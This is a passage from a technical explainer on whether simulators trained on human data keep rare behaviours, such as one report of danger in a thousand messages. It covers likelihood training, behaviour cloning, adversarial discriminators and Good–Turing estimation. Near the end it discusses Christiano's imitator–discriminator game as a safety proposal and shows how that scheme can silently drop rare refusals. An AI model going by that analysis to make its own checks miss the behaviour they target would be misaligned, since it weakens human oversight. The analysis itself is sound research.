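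The model can recover some of the loss by giving the other examples more probability than P does. These gains are limited, because for any single model, the probability that its likelihood is at least K times that of P is at most 1/K. A richer class contains more models that could beat P by chance, and the fine term accounts for this. Because P is a candidate, the model that maximum likelihood picks has at least as high a likelihood as P. Its losses therefore cannot exceed its gains, and dividing by n ln N gives the theorem.

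On 10,000 messages, about ten of which are reports of danger, the one-in-a-million model's log likelihood is about 69 lower than P's on those ten and about 10 higher on the rest. Its total is about 59 lower, so maximum likelihood would not choose it. On 1,000 messages with no reports of danger, its log likelihood is 1 higher than P's.

The argument works in only one direction. It requires no limit on how badly a model can do on an example, whereas the bounds on forward KL depend on sequence length through such a limit.

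Chen and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove either term. For the coarse term, they construct a class with about d parameters in which the coverage error of maximum likelihood is at least a constant times d/n, with probability at least one half, up to extremely large values of N. The same effect would occur if there were fifty kinds of emergency, each making up one message in a thousand. A dataset of 1,000 messages would miss about 18 of the kinds, which together make up 1.8% of behaviour, and a model with a separate frequency for each kind would give all 18 a probability of zero. For the fine term, they construct a class of 2^d + 1 models that are nearly indistinguishable at a coarse scale, and the error is still at least a constant times d/(n ln N) with probability at least one tenth. Both results concern maximum likelihood, so another method might do better.

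### When lower divergence brings worse coverage

In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, forward KL kept improving during training while coverage first improved and then got worse. The task again involved paths through a network, with four valid paths in each network. In 90% of the networks the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of network, but doing so required a calculation that was too hard for the model to learn.

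A simplified version shows how one measure can improve while the other gets worse. A model that cannot tell the networks apart has to split its probability between the two rules. An equal split gives a forward KL of ln 2, or 0.69, and makes every correct path half as likely as it should be. A 90/10 split lowers forward KL to 0.33 but makes the correct paths in the smaller group a tenth as likely as they should be. Training on log loss pushes the model from the equal split towards the 90/10 split.

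The theorem assumes realisability, which failed here because the model could not represent the target, so this experiment does not contradict it. The experiment shows what can happen when a minority behaves differently for reasons the model cannot represent. The coverage profile was also the better predictor of whether the model would find a correct path in N attempts when N was large, though the two measures were about equally good for small N.

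The first remedy is to choose between saved versions of a model by a tournament instead of by log loss. The developer compares each candidate with every other candidate and computes the share of test examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A candidate's score is the largest of these shares, and the developer chooses the candidate with the lowest score. The calculation uses only the candidates' probabilities, so the developer does not need to know P.

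Suppose the organisation has 10,000 test messages and must choose between the halving model and the one-in-a-million model. The second has the lower log loss. In a tournament at N = 100, the halving model gives every D 500 times as much probability as the other does, so the one-in-a-million model scores about 0.1%. The halving model is never worse by more than a factor of about two, so it scores zero and wins.

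In the path experiment, the tournament also picked versions of the model that found correct paths more often than the version with the lowest forward KL. The tournament's guarantee holds without realisability, but it is not tight enough for very rare behaviour. With N = 10,000, one form of the guarantee says that, up to a constant, the winner's coverage profile at a million is at most the best candidate's profile at 100, plus 1%, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The 1% alone is ten times the frequency of reports of danger. A second version, which also uses samples from the candidates, removes the 1% but requires one candidate to be reasonably close to P on every outcome.

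The second remedy, gradient normalisation, changes the training itself. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model after each example, in proportion to the slope of the log loss. On some prompts this slope grows with sequence length, so training is stable only with small steps. Those small steps make learning very slow on other prompts, where the slope is slight. Chen and colleagues prove that, with any fixed step size, this conflict can make the coverage error grow in proportion to sequence length. Gradient normalisation removes the dependence on length. It averages the slope over a batch of examples and divides that average by the sum of its size and a small constant, so no batch can move the model far. They prove the result only for linear models, which apply a softmax to fixed features of the text, and do not test it experimentally.

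### Sequences of actions

Many simulations of people involve a series of actions, each of which affects what happens next. A simulated caller writes a message, receives a reply and then decides whether to continue. A trajectory is the record of the whole series, and a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to recorded trajectories by training it to predict the next action.

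Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. The replies that a caller receives have the same probabilities whichever policy the developer fits, so they drop out of the comparison. If the true policy is one of M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²_H ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n,

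where n is the number of trajectories. D²_H is the squared Hellinger distance between the real and simulated trajectories, Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². It lies between 0 and 2 and stays finite when the model omits something, so it can have a useful limit when forward KL does not.

The constants here are explicit, so the bound can be calculated for a specific case. Outcomes at least N times too rare contribute at least (1 − 1/√N)² per unit of probability to the squared distance, so Cov_N is at most D²_H/(1 − 1/√N)². With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded conversations and δ = 5%, the squared distance is at most 0.034, so up to 4.2% of behaviour could be at least 100 times too rare. If one conversation in a thousand contains a report of danger, the organisation needs about 42,000 recorded conversations before the bound rules out such reports being 100 times too rare.

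A million candidates is also a very small class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so ln M is about 11 billion, and a bound based on counting candidates is uninformative below about 11 billion trajectories. Covering numbers can give a tighter bound, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is also conservative for modern networks. The theory explains why maximum likelihood tends towards coverage, but it does not guarantee coverage for any particular large model.

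Foster and colleagues mainly asked whether small errors accumulate. An imitator that makes one mistake may reach a situation the data do not contain, and then make more. Earlier analyses suggested that the loss could grow with the square of the trajectory's length. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the imitator's average score falls short of the expert's by at most 4R × D²_H, where R is the range of the total score for a trajectory. The imitator and the expert act identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether it is calculated over the expert's trajectories or the imitator's. The bound therefore has no extra factor for length.

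The guarantee is weaker for people because they do not always act the same way in the same situation. The upper bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that can question the expert during training.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. When they imitated networks trained to make a simulated figure walk or to play the Atari game *Beamrider*, longer trajectories did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. In all these tests the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so realisability held by design, which no one can arrange when the expert is a person.

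### When the records contain mistakes

Records of people also contain slips, such as typing errors and misclicked answers. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose recorded action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. Behaviour cloning can still learn the noisy behaviour as well as before. But if the developer wants the behaviour without the noise, the limit on the squared Hellinger distance for an expert who always acts the same way is a constant times

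(1 + η)(1 − η)^(−H−2) × ln(M/δ)/n,

where H is the number of steps. With 5% noise, the factor (1 − η)^(−H−2) is about 3 for 20 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. At 200 steps, only one recorded trajectory in about 28,500 contains no noise at all. Exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from fixed records, even if the developer knows exactly what the noise is like.

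Whether this matters depends on what the simulator is meant to reproduce. A simulator for testing message-sorting software should reproduce noisy behaviour such as typing errors. A survey researcher who wants people's settled views does not want misclicks, and faces the exponential factor if each simulated person answers many questions.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that the exponential growth disappears if the learner can act for itself and query the noisy expert for an action in each situation it reaches. They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, where the expert had a 20% chance at each step of failing, after which it produced only noise. Their method reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and two existing methods that query the expert learned nothing. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, prove a separate advantage for querying experts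 who make no mistakes, provided that developers pay for each situation rather than each trajectory and the expert can recover from the learner's errors with little loss. Neither result helps an organisation whose only data are stored messages from people it can't contact again.

### Which premises hold for people

The first premise is that the examples are independent draws from P. Data about people usually violate it, because the same person contributes many examples. Suppose that 1,000 messages come from 100 callers who send ten each, and that one caller in a thousand sends only reports of danger while nobody else sends any. D still makes up 0.1% of messages on average, but the chance that the dataset contains none is 90%, compared with 37% if the messages were independent. Treating each person's whole record as one trajectory solves this problem, because the result of Foster and colleagues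 allows any dependence within a trajectory, but n then becomes the number of people. If those people are volunteers, the guarantee covers the population of volunteers, however large the sample.

Realisability is harder to justify. It holds for a table of four frequencies, but we have no reason to think that any network exactly represents how people write or choose. When it fails, more data may not help. If the only candidates are the halving model and the one-in-a-million model, maximum likelihood on a large enough sample will almost certainly pick the second, even though the first gives every outcome at least half its true probability. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which maximum likelihood has, at every sample size, at least a one-in-four chance of choosing the model with worse coverage.

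The problem is smaller for some model classes. If the developer can also use any weighted mixture of the two models, the mixture with the lowest forward KL gives the halving model a weight of about 17%, which makes D about 11 times too rare instead of 1,000 times. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood over a convex class, such as all mixtures of a set of fixed models, approaches the coverage of the member with the lowest forward KL. Neural networks do not form a convex class in this sense. Foster and colleagues also allow for a class that does not contain the true policy, but their guarantee without a factor for length requires some member to be close to the true policy in chi-squared divergence. That divergence is infinite for a model that gives zero probability to anything people do, so the developer must already have a candidate with good coverage.

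The theorems also assume that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Training practically never does this for large networks, whether or not the data come from people. The proof still works if the model's log likelihood falls short of that of P by a small amount g per example, but the shortfall adds about g/ln N to the coverage error, up to a constant. At N = 1,000, a shortfall of 0.01 adds about 0.14%, which is more than the frequency of D. The developer cannot measure g either, since it depends on P.

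The last premise is that people use the model in situations like those in the data. The simulator that does not account for the hour makes reports of danger 50 times too rare after midnight, yet it neglects only 0.05% of all messages. If the organisation uses it only to plan the night shift, the neglected share is 5%. Because the night supplies 1% of the data, a guarantee that averages over all hours can be 100 times weaker for the night.

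The same premise fails when behaviour changes over time, and it can also fail because of what the simulation is used for. The advice line wants to test new software, but its records show how callers responded to staff. Foster and colleagues assume that the imitator acts in the same environment as the expert did. If the software replies differently from the staff, simulated callers will face situations that the stored conversations do not contain, and the guarantee will not cover how they respond.

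## What adversarial training guarantees

Maximum likelihood can only train a model that assigns a probability to each stored message. Adversarial training uses a discriminator to compare the model's messages with stored ones, so it can also train a program that turns random numbers into messages without calculating their probabilities. Its guarantee depends on what the discriminator can detect, and omitting a rare behaviour makes the model's messages only slightly easier to distinguish from real ones, even for a perfect discriminator. (The term "adversarial training" can also mean training on inputs chosen to make a model fail, which is a different method.)

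### The game between generator and discriminator

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 as the generative adversarial network, or GAN. The model that produces the messages is called the generator. In each round, it produces a batch of messages, and the discriminator sees them mixed with an equal number of real ones. The discriminator gives each message x a score S(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the message is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

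V = average of ln S(x) over real messages + average of ln(1 − S(x)) over generated messages,

and then adjusts the generator to lower V. Ideally, the rounds continue until the discriminator does no better than guessing.

Suppose that the data are unlimited and the discriminator can be any function. Then

V = Σ [P(x) ln S(x) + Q(x) ln(1 − S(x))],

and the best score for one message does not depend on the scores of the others. The slope of the term in brackets with respect to S(x) is P(x)/S(x) − Q(x)/(1 − S(x)), which is zero when

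S(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)).

The best score is ½ for a message that the generator produces at the right rate, higher if it produces the message too rarely, and lower if it produces it too often. With M = ½(P + Q), the midpoint in the definition of Jensen–Shannon divergence, this score equals P(x)/2M(x), and V becomes

V = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) + Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/M(x)) − 2 ln 2.

The two sums add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a generator that minimises V against the best possible discriminator also minimises that divergence. V reaches its lowest value, about −1.386, only when Q equals P.

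Coverage would be perfect at that point, but a generator can get very close to it without good coverage. For the model that drops reports of danger (D), V is only 0.0007 above its minimum. The best discriminator scores every A, B and C at 0.49975 instead of 0.5. It would score a D at 1, but the generator never produces one, so it never receives that score. Even a generator that produces D once in a million messages has only a 1% chance of producing any in 10,000 messages.

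This is a particular problem for text, because it consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed slightly to follow the discriminator's slope as an image's pixels can. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on training a model to imitate another model's answers, therefore uses the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, which learns from the answers the generator produces.

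Other versions of the game minimise other divergences. *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (Chandana, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses two discriminators, one trained to give high scores to real samples and the other to generated samples. It proves that the game then minimises a weighted sum of an f-divergence and its reverse. If these are forward and reverse KL, the sum is infinite when the generator omits part of the real distribution, but the game again minimises this sum only with the best possible discriminators.

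### When the discriminator is limited

No one can train a discriminator that could be any function, and such a discriminator would be undesirable with a finite dataset because it could memorise the stored messages and classify everything else as fake. If the dataset happened to contain no D, it would penalise a generator for producing one, even at the correct rate. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a normal distribution and a finite sample from it is ln 2, the largest possible value. By that measure, a perfect generator would get the worst possible score, while one that only repeated the sample would get the best.

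In practice, discriminators come from a class of neural networks with a fixed number of parameters, p. A discriminator's advantage is the difference between its average score on real messages and its average score on generated ones. Arora and colleagues define the *neural net distance* as the largest advantage that any network in the class can have. This is never more than the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any function with values between 0 and 1 can have. Successful training guarantees that no network in the class has an advantage of more than some small amount ε.

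For the model that drops D, total variation is 0.001, so no discriminator of any size can have an advantage above 0.001. The best possible discriminator would be right 50.05% of the time when judging a single message that was equally likely to be real or generated.

A limited discriminator can also miss much larger differences. Arora and colleagues first show that training on samples is reliable for the neural net distance. For any one discriminator, the average score over m random draws from P is very likely close to its average under P. Many discriminators with p parameters are similar enough that a finite list can represent them all, and the logarithm of the list's length is roughly proportional to p. A sample of about p/ε² draws, ignoring constants and logarithms, is therefore enough to bring the sample average within ε of the average under P for every discriminator at once.

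The paper's Corollary 3.2 is an unwelcome consequence of the same fact. If a generator produces only those p/ε² messages, each equally often, no discriminator in the class can distinguish its output from P with an advantage above ε, even if P contains vastly more messages. More real data does not help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

The bound is less worrying for a large discriminator. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users of AI assistants against a discriminator with 395 million parameters. With ε = 0.1, p/ε² is about 40 billion conversations, so the corollary does not show that such a discriminator would miss a collapse to a few thousand. A random sample of 40 billion messages to the advice line would also contain about 40 million D's. The corollary is mainly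 about how many distinct messages a generator can produce, and is little help in judging whether a whole kind of message disappears. For a rare kind, the tolerance ε matters more than p, because D can vanish whenever ε is 0.001 or more.

Later theory has refined this limit without removing it. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, a 2026 paper on improving generators with discriminators, describes a trade-off in which too large a set of discriminators generalises poorly and too small a set misses differences. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) divides a GAN's error into four parts: the generator's inability to reproduce the data, the discriminator's inability to imitate a benchmark class of smooth tests, sampling error in the real data, and sampling error in the generated data. The benchmark class can limit the sampling error in the real data even when the discriminator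 is much larger, so a large discriminator need not ruin the guarantee.

That guarantee covers only smooth tests, and it becomes harder to achieve when the data have many dimensions. The logarithm of the number of tests needed to represent the benchmark class to within ε grows as ε^(−d/β), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures smoothness. With d = 20 and β = 2, halving ε multiplies this logarithm by about a thousand.

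### Counting distinct outputs with the birthday test

Corollary 3.2 shows that a generator with little variety *can* win the game. Arora and Zhang (*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, 2017) tested whether real GANs have this problem. Their method is based on the birthday paradox, which is that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. In general, a random sample of about √N from N equally likely outcomes has a good chance of containing a duplicate.

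One way to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce is to draw a batch of s images, use software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs for duplicates by eye. If about half of all batches contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs (closer to 0.7s² if all outputs are equally likely). For a standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 were enough to reach that rate, which suggests at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. A design called ALI needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million.

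In a separate test on small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of the batches a GAN generated contained duplicates, even though each batch had only 50 images of cars or 50 of frogs. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so this GAN had not simply memorised its data.

Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator by a factor of about 64. The estimated number of distinct faces at first grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, consistent with the theory, and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test. They could not properly compare GANs with variational autoencoders, which train on an approximation to the likelihood, because the autoencoders' faces were too blurry for anyone to identify duplicates.

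A known weakness of the test is that one common output can cause duplicates even when the rest are endlessly varied. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing it at least twice. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a failure. That is reasonable for faces but less convincing for messages, because people often send identical ones. The organisation would therefore need to run the same test on real messages for comparison. Passing the test is also weak evidence of coverage, since a simulator with endless variations on routine questions, complaints and requests would pass even if it never produced a report of danger.

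### Fitting the discriminator to the generator

*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2019) shows how to avoid the trade-off between weak and strong discriminators by matching the discriminator to the generator. For example, a generator that can only produce bell curves cannot produce a list of p/ε² memorised points, so its discriminator only has to tell bell curves apart.

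Bai and colleagues say that discriminators have *restricted approximability* if, for every distribution in the generator's class, a small advantage for the discriminators implies a small Wasserstein distance from P. For bell curves, it is enough to use simple discriminators that stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. For generators that are invertible neural networks, they design a discriminator with one extra layer, and the Wasserstein distance is then at most about the square root of its advantage, up to factors that depend on the networks. Such generators can have an exponential number of modes, and successful training would make most of them appear.

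This addresses the general concern about lost diversity, but it does not guarantee that the model keeps D. When outcomes are measured in staff time, dropping D adds only 0.057 minutes to the Wasserstein distance.

Bai and colleagues also prove a bound on forward KL for *exponential families*, a group of models that includes a softmax over the four kinds of message. Forward KL is at most a constant times the square of the advantage. The constant grows as the smallest variance of any feature under any model in the class shrinks. If the class includes the one-in-a-million model, the variance of "this message is a D" under that model is about one in a million. The constant is then at least in the tens of billions, so an advantage of 0.001 gives no useful bound on forward KL.

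Bai and colleagues' main results assume realisability. They also disagree with Arora and Zhang about the likely cause of poor diversity. They suspect the optimisation more than the objective, because a well-trained discriminator can often still tell a GAN's output from real data, which means that training has not reached a small distance. The experiment on discriminator size suggests that capacity matters too, and both explanations could be true of the same GAN.

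### Indistinguishability without a discriminator

More recent work shows that maximum likelihood can provide the same kind of guarantee by itself. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) consider a distinguisher that takes the text so far and the next k tokens as input and outputs yes or no. They prove that if some distinguisher has an advantage a against a language model, reducing the model's probability of the text it flags lowers forward KL by at least a²/4 for every block of k tokens.

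A slightly larger network could make that correction itself. So if a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would hardly do better, no distinguisher of limited size can have much of an advantage. The developer doesn't need to build the distinguisher or know which features it would use.

The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss. The required size grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a trillion for an advantage ε of 0.001, and the required running time can grow exponentially with k.

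A low log loss therefore implies a small advantage, but not the reverse. If we treat each message as one block, the best possible advantage against the one-in-a-million model is about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of only 0.00000025 per message from correcting it. The actual forward KL is 0.0059, more than 20,000 times as much. As long as the data contain enough reports of danger, omitting them almost entirely increases a model's log loss far more than it increases a discriminator's advantage.

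### Adversarial training of language models

A fixed discriminator rewards the generator for collapsing. The best discriminator against the halving model scores routine questions at 0.49 and the other three kinds at 0.67. If those scores never changed, a generator could get the highest average score by never producing routine questions.

Gul and colleagues observed something similar in their first experiments, where simulators maximised the reward from a fixed discriminator within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps, with half of its training data from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones. The older examples matter because, as Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains, if the discriminator trains only against the generator's current strategy, the two could cycle forever.

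The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, passed Gul and colleagues' naturalness test in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol prompted to act as a user. A conversation passes if at least one of three discriminators scores it as more likely real than generated. Each conversation is tested separately, so a simulator could pass by repeating a few convincing ones. Gul and colleagues also report a "coverage" of 88%, but they mean the share of a task's requirements that the simulated user mentions.

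In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring coverage in the sense used here. They trained a language model to write stories that an AI judge would prefer to human ones. With that reward alone, more than 50% of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. They then multiplied the reward by the score of a discriminator trained on human stories. Across 15 features such as genre and pacing, the resulting stories were more varied and closer to the human frequencies.

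A discriminator can easily correct excess on this scale. If half of generated stories and a tenth of human stories are ominous, the best score for an ominous story is 0.17, and for any other it is 0.64, so the generator receives a strong signal every time it writes an ominous one. But if the generator never produces a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the target, the scores of everything else change by only 0.00025. The evaluation by Damani and colleagues could also miss such an omission, because it compared samples of 200 stories, and a feature that occurs in one story in a thousand has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

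The discriminator also corrects only the features in its input. Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When they gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the generated stories' length fluctuated during training. They list unstable training as a limitation that engineering reduced but did not eliminate.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator much further so that people can inspect it. The discriminator uses eight features of a response, including helpfulness and length, together with their squares and products. This discriminator has no advantage if the features have the same averages, variances and correlations in both distributions.

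For example, a discriminator that used only a person's position on the political scale and its square could not tell the two equal camps from the single wide bell curve with the same mean and variance. Wiliński and colleagues show that their reward improves responses according to an AI judge, but their main demonstrations came from another model, GPT-5.1, and they did not test whether the responses matched a human population.

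Researchers disagree about whether an existing language model can serve as the discriminator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use one to judge how hard it is to tell a simulated reply from what a particular user could have written, given that user's history. They report that this worked better than training simulators to match the user's actual reply. Gul and colleagues found that such judges did not reliably encourage realistic behaviour and trained their own discriminator. The two groups used different data and judging methods, and neither result shows how often the simulators produce rare behaviour.

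### Matching frequencies of situations and actions

For sequences of actions, the best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. The imitator acts in an environment, and the discriminator receives pairs of a situation and an action, such as "the caller has just received an automatic reply" and "asks for a person". The *occupancy measure* is the relative frequency of each pair over whole trajectories, usually with less weight on later steps. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the occupancy measure reduces a distribution over entire trajectories to one over single pairs.

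If ρ is the occupancy measure, GAIL looks for the policy that minimises

Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ(model) and ρ(people) − λ × entropy of the policy,

as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states it. The entropy term rewards random behaviour, and λ sets its weight. It favours rare actions: with a single situation and the advice line's four frequencies, λ = 0.01 would make the ideal model produce D about 30% too often. Any protection this gives comes from a general preference for randomness and would apply equally to actions that people almost never take.

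*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) argues that matching occupancy measures is equivalent to matching policies, because each policy has its own occupancy measure. This works if the data come from one policy that depends only on the current situation, which is not how a population of different people behaves.

For example, if the situation records only that a person is at the fork, a coin-tossing model exactly matches the occupancy measure of people who each always go left or always go right, so the GAIL discriminator cannot tell the two apart. Including each person's earlier choices in the situation would reveal the difference, but the discriminator would then have to compare many more situations.

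*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) makes the related criticism that GAIL assumes a single mode of behaviour and averages over people's different strategies, which can produce behaviour that matches nobody's. A variant called InfoGAIL adds a hidden variable that selects a strategy. At the fork, this variable could give each simulated person a fixed habit, but the frequencies of single choices still cannot determine whether it should.

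### Discriminators compared with log probability

Arbital uses Sudoku in its comparison of the two training methods to show what a discriminator does well. If people always solve the puzzles they receive and the imitator can't, the discriminator can detect the imitator's failures, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The developer then learns that the imitation is poor, which the level of the log loss alone would not show. Adversarial training does not remove differences that the discriminator cannot detect.

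In the Sudoku example, the error is visible in a single answer. When a generator omits some kind of message, a discriminator that scores one message at a time can detect the omission only because all the other kinds appear slightly too often.

Arbital also gives a computational argument for discriminators. If an efficient program can imitate a person, the imitator can score well by doing so, but nobody has a similar guarantee for models that must assign probabilities to answers. An example from Cao and Vempala shows why. A program can easily write a large number followed by its prime factors by choosing the factors first and multiplying them. A language model that writes from left to right has to factor a number it has already written, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers.

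### Meeting the machine halfway

The methods so far treat human behaviour as fixed and train the machine to match it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that the human adapt too. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes his proposal using three players. Hugh is a human who can do some task, Arthur is an AI system that learns to imitate him, and Eva is an AI system that tries to tell them apart.

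Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task in each round, and Eva guesses who produced each result. Each tries to pass as the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure, so Arthur cannot fool her by failing at the task.

The game ends when one of them can make no further progress. If Eva cannot tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur is completing the task. Otherwise, either Hugh can't complete it in a way that looks like Arthur's, or Arthur can't produce anything that looks like Hugh's. The game therefore succeeds only on tasks that Hugh and Arthur can do in ways Eva cannot tell apart. For example, it fails on the task of moving if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, even though both can move.

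In another example, from Arbital, Hugh sometimes collects a star in a video game, and Arthur cannot learn to do so. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. In ordinary imitation learning, Arthur might then waste effort chasing stars and score very few points, even if he could have matched Hugh's score by other means. In Christiano's game, Hugh notices Eva's rule and stops collecting stars. Eva trains again, and Arthur can concentrate on behaviour he can copy.

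The appeal of the proposal is safety. Arthur is rewarded only for resembling a person who is doing the task acceptably, never for results in the outside world. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, so he has a reason to avoid it. Arbital lists many practical difficulties, including keeping Eva and Arthur at roughly equal strength and making Eva's judgements understandable to Hugh.

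The problem for coverage is that Hugh changes the target. Suppose the task is to produce messages for the advice line and Arthur cannot learn to write a D. If the task does not require D's, Hugh stops writing them, and Arthur can match his new behaviour perfectly. Eva then has no advantage, but the model gives D zero probability, even though people originally wrote D's. The game achieves acceptable performance by giving up coverage of whatever Arthur cannot copy.

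The careful person who refuses one request in a thousand faces the same pressure. If Arthur cannot recognise the harmful request, Eva can identify Hugh by his refusal. Whether Hugh keeps refusing depends on the definition of the task. If success requires the refusal and Eva can tell when it is missing, Hugh has to keep refusing and the game visibly fails. If the definition omits the refusal, Hugh can stop refusing and the game appears to succeed.

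Arbital points out that researchers already make this compromise informally when they choose tasks that existing systems can perform. Choices about data can also narrow the target, whatever the reason for them. Gul and colleagues wanted to study conversations with several turns, and they filtered a collection of 3,199,860 conversations down to 199,249. Any claim about how well their simulator covers human behaviour would apply to the people and situations in the remaining 6%.

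## Rare but important cases

Total variation and the coverage profile weight each kind of message by its frequency, but missing a report of danger (D) may do thousands of times more harm than missing a routine question.

### Frequency and harm

Suppose the organisation assigns a cost c(x) to mishandling each kind of message: 1 for a routine question, 5 for a complaint, 20 for a request to speak to a person, and 10,000 for a report of danger. If f(x) is the share of messages of kind x that its sorting software mishandles, the expected loss per message is

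Σ P(x) c(x) f(x).

Software that mishandled every message would have an expected loss of 11.53, of which D accounts for 10. With these invented loss values, D makes up 0.1% of messages but 87% of the possible harm.

Suppose the software mishandles only D, and the organisation uses simulated callers to estimate the loss. The true loss is 10. The halving model would give 5, which is still alarming enough to act on. The one-in-a-billion model would give 0.00001. Pointwise coverage rules out underestimates this large for any set of costs, because if Q(x) ≥ ψP(x) for every x, then every term of the simulated loss is at least ψ times the true term, and so is the total.

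The coverage profile gives no such protection, but the organisation can adapt it by weighting each kind of message according to its share of the possible harm instead of its frequency. The neglected share for the one-in-a-billion model then rises from 0.1% to 87%. This only works for harms that someone has thought of and estimated.

### How many messages a rare case needs

If D makes up 0.1% of messages, the chance that n independent messages include no D is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 messages and 5% for 3,000. More generally, an organisation that finds no example of a type of message in n messages can be about 95% confident that its frequency is below 3/n.

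Estimating the frequency of D takes far more data than finding one example. If that frequency is p, a dataset of n messages contains np reports of D on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the typical relative error is 1/√(np). A typical error of 10% requires 100 reports, or about 100,000 messages, and about one estimate in three would still be off by more than 10%. To reduce that to one in twenty, the organisation would need about 384,000 messages. It can't replace the missing data with simulated messages, because they contain no new information about real callers, and a model retrained on its own output tends to lose rare cases.

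### Estimating what the data missed

The *missing mass* is the total probability, under P, of the outcomes that never appeared in the sample. The organisation cannot calculate it without knowing P, but can estimate it. The standard estimate is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by n. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

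To see why this works, take an outcome with probability p. It occurs exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all outcomes and dividing by n gives

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that the outcome is absent from n − 1 draws is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so this sum equals the expected missing mass of a dataset with one message fewer. This assumes only that the draws are independent.

The Good–Turing estimate is useful when there are many rare outcomes. In the earlier example of fifty kinds of emergency at 0.1% each, a sample of 1,000 messages misses about 18 kinds and contains about 18 others exactly once. The estimate of the missing probability is therefore about 18/1,000, or 1.8%, which matches the combined probability of the missed kinds. It would not identify those kinds, which are the source of the coarse term in the coverage theorem for maximum likelihood.

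If D is the only rare kind, the estimate is right on average but almost always wrong when D is missing from the dataset. In that case, almost certainly no kind occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero although the missing mass is 0.1%. If D occurs once, the estimate is 0.1% although nothing is missing.

The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. If every wording is a separate outcome, almost every long message occurs only once and the estimated missing mass is close to 100%. That estimate is correct, because the next caller will almost certainly write something that no earlier caller wrote word for word. To learn about kinds of message, the organisation has to decide which messages count as the same kind.

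### Why unseen cases require assumptions

Suppose people might send any of K kinds of rare message, but they send only one of them, at a rate of 0.1%. That kind is missing from 37% of datasets of 1,000 messages. Such a dataset looks the same whichever kind people send, so a training method with no other information must treat all K possibilities alike.

Whatever the divergence or training algorithm, the model's probabilities add up to 1, so it must give at least one of the K kinds a probability of 1/K or less. If that is the kind people really send, ψ is at most 1,000/K. With a million possible kinds, ψ could not exceed 0.001, even if all the model's output consisted of things that nobody in the data had written.

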